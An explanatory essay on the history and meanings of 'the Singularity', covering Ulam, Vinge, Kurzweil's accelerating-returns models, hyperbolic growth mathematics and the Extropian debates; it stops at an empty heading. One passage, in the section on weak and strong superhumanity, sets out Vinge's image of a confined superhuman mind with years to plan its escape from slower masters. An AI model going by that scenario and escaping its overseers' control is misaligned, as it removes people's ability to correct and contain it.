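# What "the Singularity" means: accelerating technology, greater-than-human intelligence, and the term "intelligence explosion"

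## How one word came to have two meanings

The Singularity, or technological singularity, is a hypothetical future event or period in which technology transforms human life so deeply that past experience is no longer a guide to the future. Mathematicians, computer scientists and science-fiction writers have discussed the idea since the 1950s without agreeing on what it would be. Some mean that technological change keeps accelerating until it reaches a limit. Others mean that someone creates a mind more intelligent than any human mind, either by building an artificial intelligence (AI) or by enhancing people. Evidence that one of these will happen is not necessarily evidence that the other will.

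The earliest use that later writers cite is in a memorial article for the mathematician John von Neumann, who died in February 1957. His friend Stanislaw Ulam, also a mathematician, wrote it for the American Mathematical Society. In the article, *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about accelerating technology and changes in the way people live, which together seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form.

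Ulam's account is thin evidence for what von Neumann thought. It is a single sentence in Ulam's own words, and it does not date the conversation or indicate which man brought up the word. In a letter to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, Ulam (1957) described his first draft as "written in haste". The account mentions technology and ways of life but not thinking machines, although von Neumann spent part of his last years on computers and the theory of automata.

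Thirty-five years later Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, quoted Ulam's sentence in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA symposium, and took issue with it. He wrote that von Neumann appeared to be thinking of "normal progress" and not of superhuman intellect. "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity," Vinge wrote. Without superhuman intelligence he expected "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed", in which acceleration could come to an end. He pointed to Gunther Stent, who had predicted something like a golden age that would also be the end of progress.

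Vinge later described the disagreement more gently. In a 2001 interview excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, he granted that he and von Neumann both expected a situation that nobody could know in advance. They differed over the cause. As Vinge read him, von Neumann thought technology itself would become too advanced, whereas Vinge thought it would produce something smarter than people. Vinge also recalled that the term occurred to him on a scientific panel in 1982, and that he looked for precursors when he wrote the NASA paper about ten years later. So he seems to have arrived at the word independently and later found an older use that did not quite match his own.

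### Singularities in mathematics and physics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function is undefined or goes to infinity. The usual example is 1/x, which has no value at x = 0 and grows without bound as x falls toward zero. Its graph gets closer and closer to the vertical line at x = 0 without touching it, and mathematicians call this line a vertical asymptote. The web essay *We need a better word than "Singularity"* also counts any sharp corner in a graph as a singularity, since the slope is undefined there even though nothing becomes infinite.

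Ulam may have chosen the adjective "essential" deliberately. In mathematics, a function near an essential singularity approaches no single value, finite or infinite, and instead comes arbitrarily close to every value. If Ulam meant the term technically, he was picturing a history that becomes erratic rather than a quantity that grows to infinity. A page later he compares von Neumann's political forecasting to "a sort of analytic continuation", the procedure mathematicians use to extend a function beyond the region where they already know it. That procedure fails at a singularity. This doesn't establish what either man had in mind, but it suggests that the word implied a failure of prediction from the start.

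Physicists use the word for the centre of a black hole, the remnant of a massive star that has collapsed under its own gravity. In general relativity, the density and the curvature of space-time become infinite there or, as Eden (2016) puts it in *The Singularity Controversy*, meaningless. The theory stops working at the centre. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, quotes Stephen Hawking as saying that scientific law and the ability to predict both break down there. The theory still works at the event horizon, the boundary around the centre, but no signal, not even light, can escape from inside it.

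Vinge compared the transition to a black hole from the beginning. In a short piece for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, he predicted a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". His bibliography, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, lists the piece as his first in print on the subject. The quotation refers to the centre of a black hole, but it is the horizon that hides the interior. He was closer to the physics when he told Wired (2012) that only a few types of information can get out of a black hole. (In general relativity these are its mass, spin and electric charge.) Eden concludes that the technological term comes from gravitational singularities and not from mathematical ones. That is true for Vinge but doubtful for Ulam, who was writing about a fellow mathematician several years before physicists began to say "black hole".

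Writers who define the Singularity by acceleration therefore need the asymptote, a date toward which some curve climbs. Those who define it by greater-than-human intelligence need only the horizon, a boundary past which people cannot see, so no quantity has to become infinite. Both senses appear in *Singular Visionary*, a *Wired* interview in which Kelly (1995) explained the term to readers as "the point at which a mathematical function goes infinite" and asked Vinge what it meant to him. Vinge talked instead about machines smarter than any human, and said he used the word because "things are completely unknowable beyond that point".

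### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Whether a growing quantity ever meets a vertical asymptote depends on how its growth rate responds to its size. Let x be the quantity (a population, say, or some measure of technology), x0 its starting value, t the time elapsed and k a positive constant. Exponential growth follows the equation

dx/dt = kx

which means that x gains a constant percentage of itself per unit of time. The solution is x = x0·e^(kt), and this is a finite number at every finite time, however large k may be. The doubling time never changes. Ed Felten, a computer scientist and a sceptic about the Singularity, gives the example of a bank account in Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*: at 1 percent a year the balance doubles in about 70 years, and it takes another 70 to double again. An exponential curve often looks as if it turns sharply upward at some particular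 moment, but the bend depends on the scale of the graph, and redrawing the graph moves it.

Hyperbolic growth follows

dx/dt = kx²

Here the percentage growth rate is kx, so it rises as x rises. Dividing both sides by x² and integrating gives 1/x0 − 1/x = kt, and solving for x gives

x = x0/(1 − k·x0·t)

The denominator starts at 1 and shrinks steadily until it reaches zero at t = 1/(k·x0), where the formula has a vertical asymptote. Mathematicians call this a singularity, and its date depends only on the starting size x0 and the constant k.

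Suppose two quantities both start at 1 and initially grow at 5 percent a year, so k is 0.05 in each equation.

| Year | Exponential: size | Hyperbolic: size | Hyperbolic: growth rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5% |
| 5 | 1.28 | 1.33 | 6.7% |
| 10 | 1.65 | 2.00 | 10% |
| 15 | 2.12 | 4.00 | 20% |
| 18 | 2.46 | 10.0 | 50% |
| 19 | 2.59 | 20.0 | 100% |
| 20 | 2.72 | infinite | infinite |

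After five years the curves are only about 4 percent apart and would be hard to distinguish in noisy data. After twenty years the exponential quantity has grown about 2.7 times, while the hyperbolic formula has reached infinity. The exponential quantity doubles every 13.9 years, but the hyperbolic one takes 10 years to double, then 5, then 2.5. Because each doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings take exactly 20 years in total.

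The exponent in the equation does not have to be 2. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, discusses the general form, in which x can have any exponent. Growth is slower than exponential if the exponent is below 1 and exponential if it is exactly 1. If the exponent is above 1, x reaches infinity at a finite date. An exponent of 1.1, with the same starting growth rate of 5 percent, puts the asymptote 200 years away instead of 20.

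Growth can also be faster than any exponential and still have no vertical asymptote. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives the example dx/dt = x·log(x), whose solution is a double exponential, an exponential whose exponent also grows exponentially. Its doubling times shrink too, but roughly in the pattern 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, and those times add up to infinity, so the quantity never becomes infinite in a finite time. Showing that a trend is "faster than exponential" is therefore not enough to show that it leads to a singularity.

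The best-known real case of hyperbolic growth is the human population. Sandberg describes a 1993 model by the economist Michael Kremer that explains how it could arise. A larger population has more people who can improve technology, so technology grows at a rate proportional to population. Better technology feeds more people, and the model assumes that the population always grows until output per head returns to subsistence. Together, these assumptions make the population's growth rate proportional to its size, which is the equation with the square. *Singularity as phase transition* (2011) notes that this hyperbolic trend was breaking down, mostly because of falling fertility, long before the asymptote in 2026.

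Felten argues against a literal singularity. It would require a doubling time that shrinks to zero, he says, and virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. In a comment on Felten's post, Paul Christiano disputed the second claim, saying that population growth had risen from 0.001 percent a year to 0.01, then 0.1, then 1 percent. The historical record supports Christiano. But he agreed that growth rates cannot keep rising indefinitely, and hardly anyone disputes that. Sandberg includes infinite progress in his list of meanings but remarks that few people, if any, find it plausible. The Forethought paper similarly doubts whether anyone who works with such models expects the infinity to occur.

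Modellers keep the formula because it can closely fit a long stretch of growth before it fails, and because the date of the asymptote is the latest time by which some other pattern must replace it. Sandberg quotes two researchers who describe singularities as idealisations that "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". The population curve behaved this way. Nothing real becomes infinite, but that is an objection only to people who meant infinity literally.

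### Two definitions and a mechanism

In the technological-asymptote definition, the Singularity is the point or period at which technological change becomes infinitely fast (the strict form) or too fast for people to follow (the loose form). In the transhuman-intelligence definition, it is the creation of minds more intelligent than any human, by building AI or enhancing people. Both names are descriptive labels that neither Ulam nor Vinge used.

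"Intelligence explosion", a phrase that the mathematician I. J. Good published in 1965, names a third thing, a feedback loop in which more intelligent systems design still more intelligent ones. This loop might produce very fast technological change and minds far beyond the human level, but either could in principle come about another way. The claim that humans cannot foresee events beyond a certain point is better understood as an expected consequence of the Singularity than as part of its definition, though many authors treat it as part of the definition. Sandberg counts nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature and lists the feedback loop, unpredictability and accelerating change separately. He notes that even Vinge's 1993 paper uses several of these meanings. Its opening sentence is about the acceleration of technological progress, and the paper presents greater-than-human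 intelligence as the cause of the coming change.

Readers of Vinge could easily take from him only the idea of acceleration. By 1989 a character in a story by Marc Stiegler, which the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction also excerpts, described the Singularity as a time when technology changes so fast that the effort to keep up overwhelms people. The character credits the idea to "Vernor and Vinge", mistaking one man's name for two people. In 2004 Stewart Brand, a co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, introduced a talk on the subject by the novelist Bruce Sterling. Brand (2004) wrote in *The Singularity* that the term was the common shorthand for "the runaway acceleration of technology", and he credited Vinge with introducing the concept.

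## The Singularity as the limit of accelerating technological change

The best-known advocate of the technological-asymptote definition is the American inventor Ray Kurzweil. He thinks most forecasters mistakenly expect the coming decades to bring about as much change as the last few did, because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks like a straight line. In his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he wrote that technology has advanced "(at least) exponentially" since it began, as biological evolution did before it. He added that people overestimate near-term progress because they leave out necessary details, and underestimate long-term progress because they ignore exponential growth.

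### Kurzweil's law

*Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)* describes evolution as a feedback process that uses the methods from one stage to create the next, so each stage goes faster than the one before. Evolution produced humans, humans produced technology, and humans now use that technology to make more of it. Kurzweil writes elsewhere that stone tools, fire and the wheel took tens of thousands of years, while the printing press took only about a century to spread. Engineers designed the first computers with pencil and paper. Fifty years later, a designer could choose some high-level parameters and leave twelve levels of intermediate design to a computer.

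Kurzweil accepts that no single technology improves forever. He divides progress into paradigms, or particular methods of solving a problem. Each paradigm follows an S-curve, in which growth starts slowly, becomes rapid and then levels off. As one paradigm levels off, the pressure to find a replacement increases, and the replacement continues the overall trend. His main example is computing, which moved from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and then integrated circuits. Kurzweil argues that computing power per dollar grew exponentially through all five.

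Investment strengthens the feedback because an industry whose products keep improving attracts more money, which pays for more research. The growth rate can therefore rise. In *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), Kurzweil reported that computing power had doubled every three years at the start of the twentieth century, every two years in the middle and every year at the end.

This is a stronger argument than the bare extrapolation that critics often attribute to Kurzweil, because it gives reasons why progress should accelerate and why the limits of one technology need not stop it. The second reason is harder to test. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he expected integrated circuits to slow down by about 2020 and thought carbon nanotubes were their likeliest successor. In an updated version of his chart, the seven most recent points are all Nvidia graphics processors. These are still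 integrated circuits, but they do many calculations in parallel, so the trend continued without the change of material he expected. Whether parallel processing counts as a new paradigm depends on the definition, and a broad enough one would let almost any continued improvement confirm the law.

### The 2005 definition and the 2045 date

Kurzweil's 2005 book defines the Singularity as a future period in which technological change is so fast, and its effects so deep, that "human life will be irreversibly transformed". *Reinventing humanity* (Kurzweil, 2006), an article in *The Futurist*, gives nearly the same definition. This is the loose form of the technological-asymptote definition. In the book, Kurzweil concedes that the Singularity is not literally infinite, but says it looks infinite from a limited perspective.

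Kurzweil, in *The 21st Century*, estimates that the rate of technical progress doubles every decade, so the next 20 or 25 years will bring a hundred years of progress at today's rate. The 2001 essay gives a figure of 20,000 years of progress for the whole twenty-first century. Both numbers work if one counts each decade at the rate it reaches by its end. The first decade then brings 20 years of progress, the second 40 and the tenth 10,240, for a total of about 20,500, and the first hundred years of progress take 25 years. If the rate rises smoothly instead, the century brings about 14,800 years of progress and the first hundred take 30 years. Either way, technology in 2100 would be advancing about a thousand times as fast as in 2000. That rate is still finite, and no feature of the curve marks one year as the start of the Singularity.

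Kurzweil dates the Singularity, a period of very fast change, by comparing machines with human brains, because the shape of the curve doesn't determine a date. He estimated that a human brain performs about 10^16 calculations per second, and that $1,000 would buy that much computing power by around 2020. He chose 2045 because he expected the machine intelligence created in that year to be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005.

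Kurzweil's wording has moved in the same direction. In the 2001 essay, a merger of biological and nonbiological intelligence was among the implications of the Singularity. In 2005, the merger was the fifth of six epochs in his history of the universe, and he expected the Singularity to coincide with it. The *Futurist* article mentions the merger in the sentence after the definition. The 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, is subtitled *When We Merge with AI*. In it he describes people extending their brains with artificial neurons in the cloud, and says this expansion of the mind is what he means by the Singularity. He kept the date of 2045. By 2024 his definition was close to the transhuman-intelligence one, with enhanced people as the greater minds, but his argument for it was still mainly about acceleration.

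### Whether Kurzweil's curves reach infinity

Kurzweil has written his argument as a small mathematical model. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and V the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys. He supposes that V is proportional to W, and that people gain knowledge at a rate proportional to V because better computers help them learn. Combining the two gives

dW/dt = cW

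where c is a constant. This is ordinary exponential growth. If spending on computing also grows exponentially, in proportion to e^(at), the equation becomes

dW/dt = c·e^(at)·W

and the solution is

W = W0·exp[(c/a)(e^(at) − 1)]

where W0 is the knowledge at the start. This is a double exponential, so Kurzweil's own model contains no vertical asymptote.

His data leave the matter more open than his model does, because the three round doubling times he reported fit two different curves. They were three years in 1900, two in 1950 and one in 2000. If the number of doublings per year grew exponentially from one-third in 1900 to one in 2000, it would have been 0.58 in 1950, which is a doubling time of 1.7 years and rounds to two. But the three doubling times also lie on a straight line that reaches zero in 2050, and a quantity that grew in this way would become infinite then.

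Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, pointed out in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) that many proponents of a technological singularity argue only for exponential growth, which has no mathematical singularity. Walsh called this a quibble. The objection rules out the strict form for anyone who relies on Kurzweil's model, but it doesn't affect the loose form.

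People disagree about how to measure progress or intelligence and about what level would count as the Singularity. With the strict form, they need not settle this, because a quantity that goes to infinity passes every level anyone could propose. Kendiukhov (2020) uses this advantage to defend the strict form in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, but accepts that physical limits would intervene first.

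In the loose form, whether change is "too fast to follow" depends on who is trying to follow it. In a 1998 debate about Vinge's ideas, Alexander Chislenko, a writer on AI and future technology, remarked that most people had already reached this point. The same year, members of a mailing list run by the Extropians, a movement that wanted to use technology to overcome human limits, discussed Vinge's ideas at length. In the archive of that discussion, *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), the programmer Hal Finney suggested that laboratories might produce ideas far faster than society could adopt them. He foresaw a "social shear", with some people pushing ahead while others held back. The economist Robin Hanson replied that there had always been more ideas than people could put into practice, and that the speed at which society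 absorbs change had long limited growth.

Hanson's reply points to a gap in Kurzweil's argument. If adoption is the bottleneck, faster invention leaves more inventions waiting to be adopted, and daily life need not change any faster. Kurzweil would need to show that adoption speeds up too. His printing press example is about adoption, but most of his computing data measure what engineers can build for a given price.

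### Von Foerster's population curve

The clearest test of a hyperbolic forecast comes from demography. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-born scientist at the University of Illinois, and two colleagues published a paper in *Science* with the title "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They fitted about two thousand years of population estimates with the formula

N = 179 billion/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

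where N is the number of people and t is the year. Because the exponent is almost 1, population doubles roughly every time the number of years left before the asymptote halves. The exact day was partly a joke. The margin of error was about five and a half years, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions, approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
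| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

For fifteen years the forecast looked too low, and in 1975 the world had about half a billion more people than the formula gives. But the formula required annual growth to rise from 1.5 percent in 1960 to 3.7 percent in 2000 and 14 percent in 2020. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2 percent in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1 percent. Kendiukhov puts the end of the hyperbolic trend at about 1970.

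The trend thus broke more than fifty years before the asymptote, but the break was not visible in the totals for some years. Someone who tracks only the size of a quantity can miss when its growth stops accelerating.

### Yudkowsky's halving series

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, worked out a version of the strict form for computers in his essay *Staring into the Singularity*, which he announced to a mailing list in November 1996 (Yudkowsky 1996). He started from the rule of thumb that computer speeds double every two years, and asked what would happen once computers were doing the research.

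AIs at the human level take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run on the faster machines, so they need another two years by their own reckoning but only one year by the calendar. The next doubling takes six months and the one after that three. The total is

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

and by then there have been infinitely many doublings. This is hyperbolic growth in discrete steps, since the rate of improvement is proportional to the speed already reached. If the AIs could use each small gain at once, and did not have to wait for a full doubling, the asymptote would arrive after 2.9 years instead of 4.

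Hanson quoted the passage on the mailing list in September 1998 and called it the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth. He then looked for evidence of the assumed relation. If the pace of hardware improvement depended on all human thinking, it should have risen as population tripled after 1930, but it had not. If it depended on the number of computer researchers, doubling that number should halve hardware's doubling time, and he doubted that anyone expected this. Damien Sullivan, another member of the list, observed that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next. He could see why this would produce exponential growth, but not why the growth would become explosive.

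Yudkowsky (1998) replied to Hanson the same day. He wrote that he had meant the series to illustrate positive feedback, not to serve as a technical argument, and that it did not describe "a plausible situation" as an actual scenario. He saw no justification for assuming that the doubling time would continue endlessly or that AIs would have exactly the same abilities as human researchers. He still expected something at least as dramatic, noting that the series left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and improvements in the quality of thought. He guessed that the Singularity would follow between an hour and a year after the first AI with greater-than-human scientific ability.

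The model fails once the doublings become very short. After twenty doublings the AIs run about a million times faster than at the start, and the next doubling takes one minute. In that minute they would have to design, manufacture and install a new generation of hardware. If a tenth of the original two years goes on factory work and physical experiments that faster thinking cannot shorten, no doubling can take less than 73 days, and the series no longer adds up to a finite time. Growth settles into an exponential with a doubling time of about 73 days. Even a small fixed delay removes the asymptote, although an economy would still find it very hard to keep up with computers that doubled in speed every 73 days.

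Yudkowsky's later essay *Sustained Strong Recursion* returns to the question and asks how much Intel's engineers would slow down if they had to use computers from 1998. He thought it would be "way off base" to suppose that their progress would fall back to the level of that year. Human engineers do not speed up in proportion to their computers. The series assumes that AIs doing research would, and evidence about human engineers cannot show whether that assumption is true.

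In the version of the series that Hanson quoted, computers reach human equivalence around 2035. Another version, which Papworth (2005) copied on her blog in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, gives 2021, based on computing speeds at the time, the doubling time and an estimate of the brain's processing power. The fourteen-year gap shows how much the starting assumptions matter, even with the same halving rule.

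### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson's own calculation is the most useful version of the loose form because it measures economic output and doesn't depend on anything becoming infinite. His 2000 paper, *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes*, describes the history of world output as a series of periods of steady exponential growth, separated by relatively sudden changes of pace.

| Growth mode | Doubling time of output | Speed-up over the previous mode |
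|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times |
| A further mode with a similar speed-up | 9 to 16 days | 144 to 246 times |

A further step of similar size would make the economy double about every two weeks. In one year it would double 26 times and grow about 67 million times larger. No human institution could keep up at its present speed, so this growth would satisfy the loose form. It would not satisfy the strict form, since growth within each mode is exponential. An asymptote would require an endless sequence of new modes arriving at ever-shorter intervals.

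The evidence for a further step is thin. Two changes of pace in human history are not enough to establish a pattern, and a pattern alone would not show what would cause the next change or when it would happen. The 6.3-year doubling time for industry is also a fitted estimate. It implies growth of about 12 percent a year, while the world economy has grown at roughly 3 or 4 percent in recent decades. If the real doubling time is 20 years, the same speed-up gives a next mode that doubles every one or two months. That would still be far faster than current growth, but the evidence does not support a figure as precise as "two weeks".

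### The choice of curve

Chislenko complained in 1998 that forecasters make predictably bad choices about what to extrapolate. They first plotted population, which for a time followed the hyperbolic "law". When its growth slowed, they turned to energy consumption, and when that slowed too, to expansion into space and then to computer memory and speed. He thought it natural that people pay most attention to whatever is about to peak, since that is the most exciting trend at the time, and all earlier history then looks like preparation for it. He recalled calculating with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years.

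Kurzweil's chart of computing uses one measure, calculations per second per dollar, across a century and five technologies, so he can fairly reject the complaint that he switches measures when a trend fails. But the complaint does apply when he generalizes from computing to technological change as a whole. The neuroscientist David Linden accuses Kurzweil of confusing the collection of biological data with insight into biology. Linden notes that the cost and speed of reading genomes have improved exponentially, while the understanding of genetics has grown slowly.

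In a later post of the CITP series, Felten found a similar contrast in computer chess. He plotted chess programs' Elo ratings, a standard measure of playing strength, from the 1980s onward. The ratings rose in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years, although computing capacity and algorithm performance both grew exponentially. If the same holds for intelligence in general, an exponential increase in computing power produces only steady improvement.

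However, the contrast depends partly on the scale. A player with a 100-point Elo advantage should win 64 percent of the time, and each further 100 points multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.8. Linear growth in Elo points is therefore exponential growth in the odds of winning. Walsh makes the general point that exponential growth in intelligence becomes linear on a logarithmic scale. This weakens Felten's example, but it does not help Kurzweil much either, because without an agreed unit of technological progress, whether progress is exponential depends as much on the unit as on the progress itself. Computing power per dollar and economic output avoid this problem because they have natural units, but they are narrower than what most people mean by technological change.

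### S-curves and the inflection point

The physicist Paul Davies, reviewing Kurzweil's book for *Nature*, wrote that "the key point about exponential growth is that it never lasts". The usual alternative is the logistic curve, which follows

dx/dt = kx(1 − x/L)

where L is a ceiling. While x is small the curve is almost exponential. When x reaches a tenth of the ceiling, the percentage growth rate is still 90 percent of what it was at the start, so early data say little about where the ceiling is. Theodore Modis, a physicist who forecasts with such curves, argues that nothing in nature follows a pure exponential. If Kurzweil's "knee", the bend where growth seems to take off, lies on a logistic curve, Modis expects only about another hundredfold increase before the end.

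Physical limits mean that growth cannot continue forever, but this is a weak objection to the loose form of the claim, which needs growth to last only until it outpaces human beings. Kurzweil accepts that computing has a limit but calculates that it lies trillions of times beyond what his Singularity requires. The dispute is therefore about how high the limit is. Walsh sees no reason to think that human intelligence is close to a limit, or that any limit is far above it.

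Diminishing returns could limit an AI's intelligence even if physics did not. Walsh imagines an AI system that improves itself forever, with each gain half as large as the one before, yet never exceeds twice its original intelligence. The arithmetic is the same as in Yudkowsky's series, where 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … adds up to 2, but Yudkowsky halved the time for each improvement, while Walsh halves the improvement itself. Neither gave evidence that real research follows his rule. Although Walsh doubted runaway growth, he predicted in 2016 that AI would surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years.

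Some Extropians put the S-curve into the definition itself. When Anders Sandberg classified the definitions in circulation in the 1990s, one was the "inflexion point", the moment when the S-curve of progress is steepest and starts to level off. On a logistic curve, this happens at exactly half the ceiling. This definition gives the idea of a unique moment in history a precise mathematical meaning, which the loose form lacks, but change slows down afterwards, the reverse of what many people expect. People living through the inflection point would also have trouble recognising it, since they could not know that change was at its fastest until it had slowed.

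Andrey Korotayev, a Russian researcher who studies long-term historical trends, told IQ.HSE, a publication of the Higher School of Economics in Moscow, in 2020 that a technological singularity is the point where hyperbolic acceleration gives way to slower growth, as it did for population. He estimated that one such point passed in 2018 and that another will come in about 2106, with a margin of 20 to 30 years, after a new wave of acceleration. He derived the dates from the proportions between phases in four long cycles of history, the first of which began around 40,000 BC.

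## The Singularity as the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence

In his 1993 NASA paper, which also circulates online as *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), Vinge compared the coming change to the rise of human life on Earth. Its cause would be the creation of entities more intelligent than people. This transhuman-intelligence definition refers to an event that could happen whether technology was advancing quickly or slowly at the time.

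### The four routes

Vinge thought science might produce a greater-than-human intelligence in four ways. Engineers could build a computer that is "awake" and more intelligent than any person. A large computer network, together with its users, could "wake up" as a single superhuman entity. People could become so closely connected to computers that they count as superhumanly intelligent. Or biologists could find ways to improve the human brain.

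Vinge took the number of routes as a reason for confidence, since only one has to work. But all four could fail together if computer hardware stopped improving. He noted that the first three rely heavily on better hardware, and in comments he added in 2003, printed in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), he wrote that the biological route relies on it indirectly.

Most people who imagined superhuman minds were thinking of AI, but Vinge wanted them to take networks and interfaces just as seriously. He called this approach intelligence amplification, a term that often covers biological enhancement too. He expected it to be much easier than AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. His suggestions included chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers, and software that would let a group of colleagues work as a kind of combined organism.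 He also discussed direct links to the brain. Even 100 bits per second would help stroke victims who could otherwise communicate only through menus. Tapping the optic nerve might allow about a million bits per second, but surgeons would need to know the fine structure of the visual system and place a huge number of electrodes precisely.

Vinge had hoped that amplification would be safer than AI, but he could not show that it was. One of his reviewers pointed out that enhancing individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge also thought a mind built from scratch might be more benign than an enhanced human one, because humans evolved to treat competition as deadly.

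By September 1998 he no longer considered amplification the most likely outcome. In a post that Finney and colleagues preserve, he called it foolish to bet but ranked a very sudden transition, arising from computing spread across many small devices, as most likely. He ranked no Singularity at all second, because programmers would fail to manage complexity. Amplification tied for third with "Metaman", Gregory Stock's idea of humanity and its technology as one superorganism.

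### Why greater minds would speed up progress

Vinge argued that greater-than-human intelligence would speed up progress because it could simulate the results of actions faster than people can. Natural selection tests solutions on living animals, so it can work only as fast as they live and die. People can imagine the results of an action before trying it, and he estimated that this lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. He thought minds that could run such simulations at much higher speeds would differ from humans as radically as humans differ from other animals. They could also design still more intelligent minds, which is the feedback loop Good described in 1965.

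Hanson wanted to test this reasoning. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998), he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's ideas, and 13 did. Good and Stent were among those invited but did not take part. Vinge replied to each commentator, and two weeks of open discussion followed on the Extropians' mailing list.

Hanson read Vinge as claiming that the rate of progress rises with the speed of the processors that do the thinking. He objected that progress had become much faster over the past hundred thousand years, although human brains had not sped up. He also objected that computer processors had become far faster during the twentieth century without much effect on the rate of progress. Finney answered that there might not yet be enough computing power to make a difference. He added that speed was not the only gain, because computer simulations could be larger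 and more detailed than anything a person can hold in mind.

Hanson then supposed that total computing power came to determine economic growth and kept increasing at its 1990s rate. The economy might then double every two years, growing about 41 percent a year. That would be extraordinary, but he was not sure it was fast enough to match Vinge's description of change "in the blink of an eye". Hanson's historical evidence shows that progress can accelerate without faster brains. It is weaker evidence of what much faster minds would do, since nobody has observed any.

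### Why Vinge expected it between 2005 and 2030

Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Charles Platt, a science-fiction writer, had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years for the past thirty years, so Vinge gave fixed dates, which meant his forecast could eventually turn out to be wrong.

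Vinge based his forecast mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's processing power in ten to forty years. That meant between 2002 and 2032, almost the same range as Vinge's.

The participants disagreed about how much computation a brain performs. A minority thought the largest computers of 1992 were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computation than most people believed, which could leave computers short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every two years, the first gap closes by about 2012 and the second around 2058, so Vinge's range depends on the second group being wrong.

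It also assumes that suitable software would arrive soon after the hardware. Vinge expected programming a mind to take many false starts, and thought self-aware machines would probably need hardware substantially more powerful than a brain. In 2003 he kept his dates but described software as the strongest argument against a Singularity, and one that his original paper had missed. He repeated a half-joking law from his 1998 replies, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", by which the greatest possible effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's power:

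E = c·log(H)

Here E is the effectiveness of the software, H is the power of the hardware and c is a constant. Each thousandfold increase in hardware power would add the same amount to effectiveness, so if the hardware improves exponentially, the software improves only linearly, as Felten found with chess ratings. Vinge did not claim that the law was true, and he admitted that he had no way to measure "effectiveness".

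### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge disagreed with people who thought a superhuman machine could be kept confined and used safely. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than their prisoner. Each minute for the masters would feel like almost two years to the prisoner, who would have years to plan an escape during even a short conversation.

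Vinge used the term "weak superhumanity" for the advantage of a mind that is no better than a human mind but runs faster. One way to produce such a mind would be uploading, which means copying the structure of a person's brain into a computer and running the copy at high speed. Vinge liked this scenario because it avoids most arguments that AI is impossible. He thought uploads would not become greater within themselves, though outsiders would see a form of superhumanity.

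"Strong superhumanity" would require a better mind as well as a faster one. Vinge asked whether a thousand years of life as a dog would produce any human insight. At a million times normal speed, a dog's mind would live through those years in less than nine hours, but it would presumably still have only a dog's thoughts. He added that the result might differ if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first.

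Vinge could not say exactly what strong superhumanity would be like. He expected such minds to exchange thoughts far faster than speech or writing allows, to copy and merge parts of themselves, and to expand or shrink their self-awareness to suit the problem. He thought many speculations about superintelligence were wrongly based on weak superhumanity.

Max More, a philosopher and leading Extropian, used the same distinction against him in the 1998 debate. More thought weak superhumanity would probably follow easily from human-level AI, because engineers could simply run the AI faster. He argued that strong superhumanity need not follow soon, since human scientists already have human-level intelligence and have not worked out how to raise it. A community of researchers can also match some of the advantages of a fast mind by dividing up the work. More expected a "surge" rather than a Singularity,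 because even a very intelligent machine would need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people and institutions.

The dog example supports Vinge's claim that speed is not enough, but it does not prove that a mind could be as far above humans as humans are above dogs. People can use language, writing and mathematics to work on ideas that no one is born understanding. If these abilities are general enough, a very fast human mind could in time reach many of the conclusions of a better one, but if they are not, there is a limit to what weak superhumanity could achieve. The same question arises in the argument over whether people could understand superhuman minds.

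### Acceleration as a consequence

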